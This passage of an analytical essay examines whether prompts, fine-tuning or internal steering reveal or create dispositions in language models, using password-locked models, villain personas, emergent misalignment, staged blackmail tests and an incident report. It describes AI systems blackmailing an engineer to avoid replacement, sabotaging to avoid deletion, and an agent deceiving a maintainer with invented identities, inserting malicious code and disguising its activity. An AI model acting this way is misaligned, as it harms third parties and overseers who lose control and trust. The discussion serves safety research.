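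Suppose the model has a 1 in 8 chance of producing each of the 20 passages on a given try. A user who accepted the first sample at each step would essentially never get the whole series, but one who resampled until the right passage appeared would need 8 samples per step on average, or 160 in total, which would take an afternoon. The finished text would contain the 20 chosen passages, all written by the model, but not the 140 or so that the user discarded.

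Sixty bits is an upper limit. With exactly 8 samples at each step, none of them would be the right passage about a third of the time. All 20 right passages would turn up in only about 1 attempt in 4,500, so the user's choices would supply about 48 bits. Users also choose for many reasons at once, and picking the best-written of eight calm replies adds nothing toward a frightened one. Janus found that users could control almost any feature of a story this way, but only a limited number at once, as one would expect if each choice supplies only a few bits.

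Curation matters for the forty-turn transcript because chat programs usually let users regenerate a reply. In the section on prior probability, the model said "I might" about 11 percent of the time when asked about preferences. Those replies increased the frightened robot's weight, but the model's denials offset the increase on average. A user who regenerates the reply until the model says "I might" gets the increase every time, and each time contributes 3.2 bits of selection. Repeating this throughout the conversation could make a frightened speaker almost inevitable. The user's messages could all be neutral, and a reader would see only a model that gradually seemed to become afraid on its own.

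Testers also supply information when they search for prompts. The best of a million prompts can produce a behavior at most a million times as often as the average one, so the search can supply up to about 20 bits, even if the chosen prompt never mentions the behavior. Readers can't tell how much of a published result came from selection unless they know how many prompts and replies the testers discarded.

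Selecting among a model's outputs seems to produce far more than the selector puts in, as janus noticed early on. Before building Loom, janus steered a GPT-3 story toward a character who might explain something called the "Loom Space". In one branch, the model wrote an operating manual for a device much like the program janus later built. Janus's choices had pushed the story in that direction, but janus hadn't decided that there would be a manual or written any of it.

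### The villain objection

The proposal counts a behavior as revealed to the extent that the model supplied the information in it. The main objection is that this implies a model that plays a villain on request was already a villain. A user can type "play a villain" and get several pages of threats, schemes and contempt for the hero. The instruction contains very few bits of information and the response contains thousands, so the proposal would count nearly all of the villainy as revealed. But a good novelist could write the same pages on request, and nobody would conclude that the novelist was a villain.

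Suppose the villain's speech is 2,000 tokens long. Specifying it might take 8,000 bits for a reader who knows English but hasn't seen the instruction. The model's predictions, given the instruction, reduce that to 5,000. Those 5,000 bits came from the random draws, and another run would produce a different speech. The instruction and the weights together contributed the other 3,000. If the instruction has a description length of 15 bits, it can account for at most 15 of them, so the weights contributed about 200 times as much as the user did. This ratio would roughly double if the speech were twice as long, but we would know no more about the model's character.

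The writer Ted Chiang suggests that a ten-thousand-word story requires something like ten thousand choices, and that a person who writes a hundred-word prompt has made only about a hundred of them. The program has to make the rest, so in his view the person did little of the creative work. The same is true of the user who asked for a villain. But the choices differ in importance. The user decided there would be a villain at all, and the model made its thousands of choices after that.

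So we have to count the bits that select a character separately from the content the model then adds. Pressing two buttons on a jukebox plays three minutes of music. The buttons don't contain the music, so it must have been in the machine, but that doesn't mean the jukebox was inclined to play that song. If villains have a weight of 1 in 1,000 among the characters a model might play, selecting one takes about 10 bits, whether the portrayal turns out to be crude or brilliant.

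The content shows a capability. A model that writes a convincing villain after a three-word prompt has shown that it can write villains, in a way that a model that merely copies out a villain's speech has not. The proposal improves on reachability here because it discounts dictated text without a rule about which prompts to ban. It also doesn't require the content to exist in the weights as finished text. Schwarzschild and his co-authors mention in a footnote that a chat model can respond to "count from 1 to 1000" with all thousand numbers, which gives a very high compression ratio. A model that has learned how to count can do this without having stored the list. They treat such cases as a gray area for copyright and leave them aside. Writing villains is probably more like counting than like reciting a famous quote, since the model can produce new threats indefinitely.

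A propensity is what a system tends to do when nothing demands it, and the content of a prompted response is almost no evidence of one. The relevant measure is the number of bits needed to select the character. The more bits it takes, the less the model tends to play that character on its own. But this number is the character's prior probability on a logarithmic scale. Wolf and colleagues' estimates for two unwanted behaviors, for example, come to between 26 and 43 bits. Measuring propensity this way therefore has the same difficulties as using the prior, including the need to decide which context to start from.

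The same distinction applies to fine-tuning. If one example is enough to get a model to solve a kind of problem, the model already had most of the skill, but its needing the example suggests that it wasn't inclined to use it. Researchers who speak of "latent capabilities" mean abilities that a little training can bring out, while people who say that a model has a latent fear of shutdown usually mean that the fear is already active, at least faintly. For dangerous knowledge, it may only matter whether a little training can bring it out. *Bits That Count* points out that a model that already knows how to do harm poses a different risk from one that would have to learn. In the shutdown case, bringing out a plea for survival with a little training shows only that the model can write one, which we could have guessed from the amount of science fiction in its training text.

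Content can still be evidence of a propensity when the prompt didn't specify it. "Play a villain" doesn't specify what kind. Suppose that 30 percent of a model's villains are machines afraid of being switched off, compared with 1 percent of the villains in its training text. The instruction can't explain the difference, so the model has a tendency to write villains that way, and one could express its size as log₂ 30, or about 5 bits. Testers would need many samples to establish such a tendency, since any single choice may be due to chance.

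This suggests a way to examine the forty-turn transcript. Testers could generate a few hundred alternative replies from the point just before the last one. By then the user has helped create a character with something to lose, but may not have indicated what. If the replies mention forgetting the conversation, being copied and being shut down about equally often, the model was drawing on familiar ideas about machines to fill in what the user left out. If nearly all of them mention shutdown, even when testers start from other conversations about loss, the model has a tendency that these users did not supply. That tendency would still concern what such a character fears once a conversation has called for one.

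The practical significance of the number of bits needed to select a character also depends on the user. If selecting a villain takes 10 bits, a user who wants one can easily supply them with a three-word request. A user who doesn't want a villain and writes nothing that favors one has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting one.

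## Six cases on which the definitions disagree

In each of the following cases, a behavior appears just after a user types a password, gives an instruction, asks an ordinary question or holds a long conversation, or after researchers train the network further or change its internal activity. We can ask whether the disposition was there beforehand, and compare what each definition implies with the answer most people would accept.

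### A skill behind a password

Researchers seldom know everything a model can do, so it is hard to check whether a method for finding hidden skills works. One solution is to hide a skill on purpose, as Greenblatt and colleagues did in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained a model to give strong answers when a problem came with a password and weak answers otherwise. The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Four fifths of the weak examples included a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so the model had to learn to respond only to the right one.

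Anyone who knew about this training would say that the model had the skill before a user typed the password. The share of information leads to the same conclusion, because the password contains nothing about how to solve the problems. Even if the password were ten arbitrary tokens, it would carry only about 156 bits, or less than a sixth of a bit for each of a thousand different problems. The solutions must therefore have come from the weights.

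By the prior definition, the password created the skill, because a strong answer was very unlikely without it. Average robustness gives the same result, because ordinary prompts almost never include the password. Both measures accurately reflect the model's tendency to answer badly and are wrong only as measures of what it can do.

Reachability gives the right answer if the tester can use the password. A tester who doesn't know it has to search for it. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of finding such skills without the password. It tested standard password-locked models and introduced a new kind, built with a technique called circuit-breaking to be harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the full skill of both kinds, but steering their internal activity did not. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning brought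 out the skill of the new kind.

A tester who could only prompt the model would therefore have concluded that it couldn't write the code, while a user with the password would have received the code immediately. Success after fine-tuning doesn't normally prove that a model already had a skill, but in this case the password shows that it did.

### A villain on request

Reachability and a simple count of information both give the wrong answer for a model that plays a villain. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) on questions that invite harmful replies. The models gave harmful replies 0.5 to 4.5 percent of the time when asked only the question, and 65.3 to 88.5 percent of the time when a prompt first assigned them a bad character, such as a violent extremist.

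The assigned characters therefore supplied between 3.9 and 7.5 bits toward a harmful reply, however the low and high rates are paired. Most people would say that the prompter created the villain and the model showed only that it could play one. The prior and robustness definitions both support this view, since harmful replies were rare without an assigned character.

Under the reachability definition, each model was both a latent villain and a latent saint, because some prompt produced each character. Simply counting information also gives the wrong answer, unless we count only the bits that select the character and leave out the villain's lines.

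Lu and colleagues also had Qwen play a role while answering an unrelated question, then asked it a harmful one. Playing an angel and playing a demon moved its internal activity about equally far from its usual state, but it gave more harmful replies as the demon. The harm therefore came partly from the character the prompter chose, and not only from the model no longer acting as an assistant.

### The helpful assistant

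A chatbot's helpfulness is probably the least controversial example of a disposition in a language model. Developers trained the model to be helpful, and asking it how to repair a bicycle reveals that disposition.

To study how firmly models hold this role, Lu and colleagues asked each of the three models to play 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a bard. They recorded the model's average internal activity for each character and for its ordinary replies. The difference between the ordinary replies and the average character gave a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this direction indicates how much it is acting like its usual assistant.

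On the main dimension along which the characters differed, the usual assistant was 3 percent of the way in from one end, near the consultants and reviewers, so it was not an average of all the characters. The ghosts and bards were toward the other end.

The assistant character also tended to return after a prompt had displaced it. In one conversation, Qwen gave unethical advice after it was instructed to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. The user then asked ordinary questions about investing. After Qwen had given several explanations, its internal activity returned to its usual range, and it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs. The original instruction was still in the context, so Qwen was departing from a pattern that the context supported. Zare proposed this kind of recovery as a sign of a stable disposition, though a single conversation is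 weak evidence.

Robustness captures this stability best. Suppose two chatbots are each helpful in 99 percent of new chats, but after one rude message the first is helpful only 60 percent of the time, while the second doesn't change. Both have the same prior for helpfulness, and neither needs information from the user to be helpful at the start. Only testing in further contexts shows that the second has the firmer disposition. Reachability also counts helpfulness as latent, but it would count rudeness as latent too.

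The prior definition also counts helpfulness as latent if we start from the chatbot rather than its base model. But even base models already have some of what makes up the assistant. When Lu and colleagues pushed the internal activity of two base models along the Assistant Axis, the models more often described themselves as people such as therapists and consultants.

### Drift during a long conversation

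Lu and colleagues used the same axis to follow a model through a conversation. They had other AI models play users in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talk about emotional problems, and philosophical discussion of AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, with up to 15 turns in each. The three models drifted slightly when helping with coding and writing but stayed within their usual range. In the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved much further from the assistant. This happened with all three models, whichever of the three other AI models played the user.

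The researchers also found that requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the model close to the assistant. Messages that revealed emotional distress, asked for a particular literary voice or pressed the model to describe its own experience moved it away.

The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the model's position along the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. The researchers conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the user's latest message rather than on its own previous position.

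This complicates the idea that a long conversation gradually installs a disposition. The earlier turns may matter mainly because they lead the user to write a message that would have had much the same effect in a new chat. The copying test proposed for the forty-turn transcript could check this.

Drift can have serious effects. In a long discussion of AI consciousness, Qwen told a simulated user, whose family had become worried, that the user was not losing touch with reality. The researchers then replayed the user's messages while keeping the network's activity from moving too far from the assistant. At each chosen layer of the network, they replaced the activity h with

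h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the direction of the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the network's position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1 and τ is 5, the formula adds 2 to a position of 3 and nothing to a position of 7. With the position limited this way, Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions. In the villain tests, the same method reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 percent without reducing overall performance on four tests of ability.

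The replay is better evidence of what caused the behavior than the original transcript, because it kept the user's messages the same and changed only the internal activity. It suggests that movement along the axis is part of the basis for the harmful replies. But leaving the assistant role doesn't always lead to harm. In the experiment with the angel and the demon, a model's position correlated only moderately with its later rate of harmful replies, between 0.39 and 0.52.

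These models seem disposed to drift in certain kinds of conversation. An if-then version of robustness gives this result, because the drift appears across many conversations about emotions or AI and is slight in conversations about code.

By the prior definition, the user's messages created the drift, because the model began each conversation as an ordinary assistant. Counting the information in those messages gives the same answer. Neither measure reflects that many different conversations had a similar effect although nobody told the model to change character. The drift is latent under the reachability definition, but it would be even if only one of the 100 conversations had produced it.

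These results come from simulated users and three open models that were not among the most advanced of their time. But if the model in the forty-turn transcript behaves like those models, the user who kept asking about its preferences may have revealed a general tendency to leave the assistant role in such conversations, though not a fear of being shut down that existed before the conversation.

### Bad behavior that spreads beyond its training

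Unlike a prompt, further training changes the weights, so it can create a disposition in them. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 percent of the trained model's answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had selected, but only 6 percent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

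After training on 6,000 examples of flawed code, the model praised dictators and recommended crimes, though the examples included no instructions to do either. In a comparison, Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, and most of the broader misbehavior disappeared. This suggests the model had learned something about what sort of assistant would secretly write bad code, not just how to write it.

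According to the persona selection model, training on bad code selected a malicious character that the language model had already learned from its original training text. The alternative is that training built a new tendency.

Researchers at OpenAI found evidence for selection in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into many simpler features, to compare GPT-4o before and after it learned to give bad advice. One feature that became more active also responded strongly to speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original model's activity made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from the retrained models' activity suppressed their misbehavior.

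Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each answer. A score carries far less information than a full written example. It would be surprising if the model had learned a whole malicious character from scores alone, so it probably already had much of what it needed.

Nadaf looked for this structure before any harmful training. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same replies twice, with the speaker described once as dangerously reckless and once as careful. The differences in the network's activity between the two readings were similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing this shared pattern from the activity throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same dimension had almost no effect. Adding the pattern to the original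 model raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to as much as 45.4 percent.

This is strong evidence that the model already had something that could produce the behavior. However, with the pattern removed, the model also failed to learn the bad advice it was supposed to learn, so the intervention may have made it unable to play any reckless adviser. The results come from a single post-trained model, so they don't show that the pattern came from the original training text. Nadaf also failed to reproduce an important part of the first finding. After training on insecure code, his models gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent when the same code was presented as educational.

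Two other papers support an earlier origin. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models and searched a million web documents for text connected with them. The search returned many stories about villains and domination. (This is not the philosopher Vetter discussed earlier.) *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before the harmful training could help predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterward.

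The training method also matters. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same insecure code in two ways. When they trained only a small set of added weights, 3.4 percent of its answers were misaligned. When they trained all the weights, the rate was 0.3 percent, and the network's activity moved away from the malicious character. That character was already available in both cases, but only training the added weights made much use of it.

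Other results count against the idea that training simply selects a single coherent villain, because a model can behave maliciously while consistently identifying as a good assistant. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained a Qwen model on six kinds of harmful example. After training on risky financial advice, extreme sports or bad medical advice, the model nearly always chose a description of a misaligned AI as the better description of itself. After training on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice, it always chose the description of an aligned AI. Yet these last three versions gave at least one harmful reply in ten attempts on 65 to 97 percent of the test questions.

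The harmful training may also damage a model's ability to play other characters. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked models from four families to answer a moral questionnaire as each of 100 people, repeating every question ten times. A measure of how consistently the models answered as the same person fell by 75 percent on average after training on insecure code. It also fell by 60 percent after training on secure code, so much of the damage came from further training of any kind, but the drop was larger after insecure code in all four families. A shift toward one bad character wouldn't by itself explain why the models played other people less consistently.

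Some findings may also depend on accidental features of the training data. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first seemed to show that a few good examples could quickly reverse the misalignment, but much of this effect came from differences in answer length. This is a reason for caution about similar results, including Wang and colleagues' finding that a few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior.

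Overall, the evidence suggests that training selects an existing character rather than building a malicious one from nothing, but that description is too simple. Training seems to strengthen several existing traits, in a combination that depends on the examples and the training method, and it may also damage other parts of the model. The tendency to misbehave in ordinary conversations is new, however. In Nadaf's tests, the original model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts.

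The prior definition can describe this combination reasonably well. Training raised the weight of malicious speakers, which had been very low. The damage that Costa and Vicente found would be a change in the speakers themselves. Robustness also reflects the new tendency, although the tendency's size depends on the questions, as the difference between 20 and 6 percent shows. But the rate of bad answers doesn't show whether the traits behind them already existed.

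Training hardly changed anything by the reachability definition, because a prompt could already make an ordinary chatbot play a villain. But the result worries people because users now receive malicious answers without asking for them, which this definition doesn't capture. The share-of-information definition helps explain how examples of bad code led to praise for dictators, since the model must have supplied most of that content, but it doesn't show how often the praise will appear.

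When a user asks the retrained model an innocent question and gets a malicious answer, the user has revealed the model's tendency to give such answers. The people who retrained the model created that tendency, even though they used traits it already had.

### A skill that ordinary prompts cannot bring out

The last case comes from small image generators, not language models. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained networks to draw circles from a description of their size and color. The training pictures included large red, large blue and small red circles, but no small blue ones. The researchers then tested whether the networks could combine what they had learned to draw one.

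Given an ordinary description, some of the five networks succeeded after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. But when the researchers strengthened the part of the networks' internal activity that represented blue, all five succeeded after about 6,000 steps. In an experiment with photographs of faces, the network still could not draw women with hats from an ordinary description after two million steps, but it could once the researchers changed its internal activity.

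The same intervention failed on earlier versions of the networks, so it wasn't enough to produce the picture by itself. It worked later because of something the networks had learned by around step 6,000. This counts against the objection that the intervention created the skill, as an electro-fink makes a dead wire live.

Park and colleagues also took the description-processing part of a fully trained network and put it into earlier versions of the same network. With that part in place, the network could draw small blue circles from ordinary descriptions starting at about the stage of training where the internal intervention had started to work. This suggests that later training mainly taught the network to connect the description with a skill it already had.

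Most people would probably accept that the skill was present before an ordinary prompt could bring it out. The prior and robustness definitions do not count it as present, because the networks did not draw the circles from ordinary descriptions. The skill was reachable only if the tester is allowed to exaggerate the description of the color. The researchers found that a description with values beyond those for ordinary blue worked at about the same stage as the internal intervention.

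The definition that measures how much information the intervention supplied gives the most plausible answer, if we extend it from prompts to changes inside a network. Strengthening the representation of blue supplies some information about the color but none about how to draw a circle, so that information must have come from the network.

In language models, internal interventions do not always bring out a hidden skill before prompting does. In Hofstätter and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, prompting succeeded but steering the model's internal activations failed. Failure with either method is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a skill.

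### Whether one definition fits all six cases

The table shows whether each definition counts the behavior as revealed or created. For emergent misalignment, this means revealed or created by the further training.

| Case | Prior probability | Robustness | Reachability | Share of information | Most plausible answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked skill | Created | Created on average; revealed if the condition is the password | Revealed if the tester may use the password | Revealed | Revealed |
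| Villain on request | Created | Created | Revealed | Content revealed; choice of character created | Created |
| Assistant's helpfulness | Revealed if we start from the chatbot | Revealed | Revealed, but so is unhelpfulness | Revealed | Revealed |
| Drift in conversation | Created | Revealed for certain kinds of conversation | Revealed | Created | Revealed as a tendency in those conversations |
| Emergent misalignment | Created by raising a low prior | Created | Already present | Content mostly revealed | New tendency made largely from existing traits |
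| Hidden drawing skill | Not yet present | Not yet present | Revealed if exaggerated descriptions count | Revealed if internal changes count | Already present |

None of the definitions gives the most plausible answer in all six cases. Reachability is the least useful for tendencies because it treats the villain, the helpful assistant and the drifting assistant alike. The prior works well for the villain, but it misses the two hidden skills and the regular pattern in the drifting conversations.

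The if-then version of robustness comes closest to handling all six cases. It can describe a model that solves problems when it sees a password, plays a villain when told to, helps in ordinary chats and drifts in emotional ones. But it can't distinguish a password from a prompt that contains the answers. A model might reliably answer correctly with either prompt, even though it solves the problems when given the password and only copies when given the answers. To tell these apart, we need to know how much information the prompt supplied.

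The definition based on the share of information has the reverse problem, because the content a model supplies is evidence of a skill but very little evidence of a tendency. A definition that works for skills therefore tends to fail for tendencies, and vice versa.

We could use two definitions, the share of information for skills and if-then robustness for tendencies. Together they handle the password, the villain, the assistant and the drifting conversations, as well as the hidden drawing skill if internal changes count. We need both for emergent misalignment, because the model already had much of the material for its malicious answers but did not ordinarily give them. Even then, we would need evidence from inside the network to tell whether training had strengthened one character or several separate traits.

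## What depends on the choice of definition

A definition of "disposition" that suits one purpose can be misleading for another. A safety tester may ask whether a model had a tendency all along in order to predict what it will do. A court may ask the same question to decide whom to hold responsible for what the model did. A user with a striking transcript may ask it too, usually to say something about the model's character.

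### A staged blackmail

Much of the argument about safety tests concerns a single scenario. The programmer Willison reports in *Agentic Misalignment* that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. In June 2025 Anthropic published a longer study of 16 models, also called *Agentic Misalignment*, in which models from several companies attempted blackmail.

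The blogger thezvi, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, quotes Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, on how they built the scenario. They tried hundreds of prompts on Claude and never told it to blackmail anyone, but they added details that closed off its other options. The chief executive was unreachable, other employees had already failed to change the chief technology officer's mind, and the deadline was close.

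Lynch also reported that when the researchers asked Claude whether the situation was real or a test, it attempted blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of those where it concluded it was a test. These figures don't prove that believing the scenario makes the model more likely to attempt blackmail, because the researchers sorted the runs by the model's own conclusion. Something else in its reasoning could have influenced both that conclusion and the decision to attempt blackmail.

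The 55 percent is also the rate in one context that researchers had searched for, so it doesn't measure how often Claude blackmails people in general.

### Whether the scenario manufactured the blackmail

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Herb Terrace recorded sessions with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

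It is easy to make the same mistake about language models, because they do nothing until someone gives them an input. Summerfield and his co-authors accept that the blackmail scenario shows what models can do, but argue that it shows little about propensity, since nobody knows whether a less contrived scenario would have the same result. They compare the model to an actor who can play a gangster without being inclined to kneecap anyone offstage.

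They also describe a control that many such tests lack. A typical test of resistance to shutdown gives a model two conflicting instructions, such as to solve as many problems as possible and to shut itself down. The control gives it a harmless conflict, such as telling it to recommend one dessert and then mentioning that another is better. The model might waver in the same way, though wavering over shutdown sounds more menacing. If wavering is equally common in both tests, the shutdown test has measured how the model handles conflicting instructions, and its result has nothing to do with survival.

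Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whose reply thezvi summarizes, defended the study as an existence proof. He argued that Anthropic had trained its models not to behave this way even in far-fetched situations, so even one case where they do is evidence that the training failed. He attributed the blackmail to the simulator underneath the assistant but didn't think this made it acceptable.

The two sides mostly use different definitions. An existence proof shows that some prompt can produce the behavior without asking for it. Summerfield and colleagues want to know how robust the behavior is and how much of it the researchers supplied. Anthropic's study supports the claim that at least one detailed scenario often leads to blackmail without any instruction to commit it, but not a claim about how often agents will blackmail people at work. The affair in the company's emails was also a strong hint,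 although nobody told the model to use it.

Two points favor Anthropic. The comparison with an actor is weaker for agents, because an actor who plays a gangster doesn't hurt anyone, while an agent that plays a blackmailer may send the email. The search for prompts also can't explain the whole result. According to Lynch, prompts the researchers had tuned on Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked unchanged on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1. Picking the best of several hundred prompts can supply eight or nine bits toward blackmail in the model used for picking, but none in a model the researchers haven't tried, unless the two models already respond alike.

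### Changing the scenario

Nostalgebraist, who had harshly criticized the study, rewrote the scenario to look more like ordinary business use. Claude Opus 4 still often acted strategically to preserve itself, which nostalgebraist found more alarming than the original result. In these versions, the behavior seemed to depend heavily on a line in the system prompt about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. Lynch said that the behavior persisted without the line. The two reports could both be true, because nostalgebraist had changed the rest of the scenario.

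Researchers at Google DeepMind have made such changes more systematically. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 percent of a set of simulated tasks, and in up to 8 percent when an automated tester tried to provoke them. In one scenario, a model had to summarize a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it. The rate of sabotage fell from 6.2 percent to 0.2 percent when another automated system removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights. That sentence therefore supplied about 5 bits toward sabotage. Removing a description of the model as "a powerful agentic AI" in a "sandboxed environment" reduced the rate further.

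A critic could say that the sentence created the sabotage. In the discussion of the work, one commenter argues that a model this sensitive to trigger phrases is in effect misaligned, because people will never avoid them all. The if-then version of robustness is compatible with both views. The model had a small but real tendency to commit sabotage if a document contained a threat to erase it, and hardly any tendency otherwise. How much this matters depends on how often real documents contain such threats.

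*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* asks for a measure of how "agentic" a prompt is, so that testers could compare the prompts they invent with those businesses write. Testers could then measure prompts somewhat as physicists measure the force of hammer blows.

The DeepMind researchers also ran tests without a staged threat. They gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's real alignment-research code, and the models could weaken a safeguard, such as a system for detecting scheming, in the course of the work. Sabotage in these tests would be much better evidence of a tendency, because the prompt would have supplied neither a motive nor the idea. The researchers concluded that current Gemini models do not appear to be coherently misaligned, though prompts can lead them into sophisticated scheming.

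A test can also stop measuring a tendency once developers train models to pass it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's attempts to remove the blackmail. In one experiment, they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar scenarios. Its average rate of misbehavior on three staged tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also gave good reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

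Training on scenarios like the blackmail test didn't reduce misbehavior on a separate set of automated checks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never resorted to blackmail, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A tester who defined the disposition by the blackmail scenario would have concluded that the model no longer had it.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original behavior came from a gap in training. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of chats, so when the model had to act as an agent in a dramatic situation, it fell back on what its original training text had led it to expect from AIs in stories. If they are right, the scenario revealed the model's prior for AI characters. As evidence, they report that further training on documents about Claude's intended character and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced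 the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

### Actions that nobody requested

AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes a case in which nobody staged a temptation. AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, where Summerfield and his co-authors worked when they wrote their critique. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, giving each agent a task such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations on the internet.

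In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

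AISI ran the agents under unusual conditions. It gave them open access to the internet, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and didn't tell them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended limits. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior, because some agents went beyond those limits even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their targets were real.

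| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 therefore took unsanctioned action in about 21 percent of its runs. A sample of this size would be compatible with a true rate from about 10 to 36 percent if the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left, so they were partly responding to text that another agent had written. The count of 19 actions is even less useful as a rate, because most of them came from one agent's continuous effort.

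The result shows only that Mythos 5 went after real targets in roughly a fifth of its runs on this exercise, with open internet access, no filters and no stated limits. It doesn't show how often the public version of the model would do so, let alone how often this would happen in ordinary chats.

It is still better evidence of a tendency than the blackmail scenario, for which Anthropic's researchers supplied the secret, the motive and the deadline. AISI asked for a solution to a hacking problem, and the model came up with the plan to deceive a maintainer with invented people. A skeptic could reply that the exercise cast the agent as an attacker. This would explain why it attacked the simulated network, but it would explain why the agent chose real targets only if the agent thought they were part of the exercise.

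For the maintainer, whether the behavior can be reached at all matters more than how often it occurs. One approval could have been enough to spread the malicious code, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

Summerfield and his co-authors had argued that a model with the capability to scheme but no propensity is much less worrying, because people can tell a compliant model what to do. AISI's agents had no such instructions, so the incident doesn't refute this. But there is some reason to doubt that instructions would have been enough. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a study of models that cheat on tasks, concludes that a sentence in the prompt is a weak safeguard. The sentence had the strongest effect on a model called Kimi K3, and even its rate of cheating fell only from 95 to 43 percent.

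### Predisposition before the first contact

Defendants have already used the idea that a prompt only reveals what is in a model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a dispute over AlienChat, a subscription app built on another company's language model. The defendants argued that the ability to write sexual content was inherent in the model and that their app merely exposed it. This was in effect a defense based on reachability, but the dispute was about why the app regularly produced this content, which is a matter of robustness. The conclusion was that the developers' additions had changed how the whole system behaved, even though they hadn't modified the model.

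American law has a more developed way to separate creating a disposition from revealing one. A person who pleads entrapment claims that the government created the crime it is prosecuting. Under the subjective test used in federal courts, if government agents induced the crime, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant was disposed to commit it before the agents first approached him. In *Sorrells* (1932), an agent induced the crime by repeatedly asking a man for illegal liquor and appealing to him as a fellow veteran. In *Sherman* (1958), an agent did so by pretending to be in drug withdrawal and begging for help in buying drugs.

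The closest parallel to the forty-turn transcript is the U.S. Supreme Court case *Jacobson v. United States* (1992). Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, had bought two magazines with nude photographs of boys when doing so was legal. After the law on child pornography changed, two government agencies spent 26 months writing to him as five invented organizations and a pen pal. The letters asked about his interests and attacked censorship. He then ordered an illegal magazine from a catalog the government had sent him.

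The Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four. The majority accepted that Jacobson was predisposed to break the law by the time he placed the order, but held that the government hadn't proved that this predisposition was independent of its own letters. In Martin's example, this is like showing that the wire was live when current flowed, but not that it was live before the machine touched it.

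The pen pal used what the inspector called "mirroring", reflecting back whatever interests Jacobson expressed. A user does much the same by building on each remark a model makes about its preferences.

To apply the subjective test to a model, a tester would go back to before the user's first message and give the model a plain opportunity to misbehave. According to the majority, a person who promptly accepts a simple offer shows that he was already willing. In the earlier example, forty turns raised the rate of the sentence about shutdown from 1 to 400 per 1,000 replies. If the behavior were a crime, those figures would suggest that the user had implanted the disposition.

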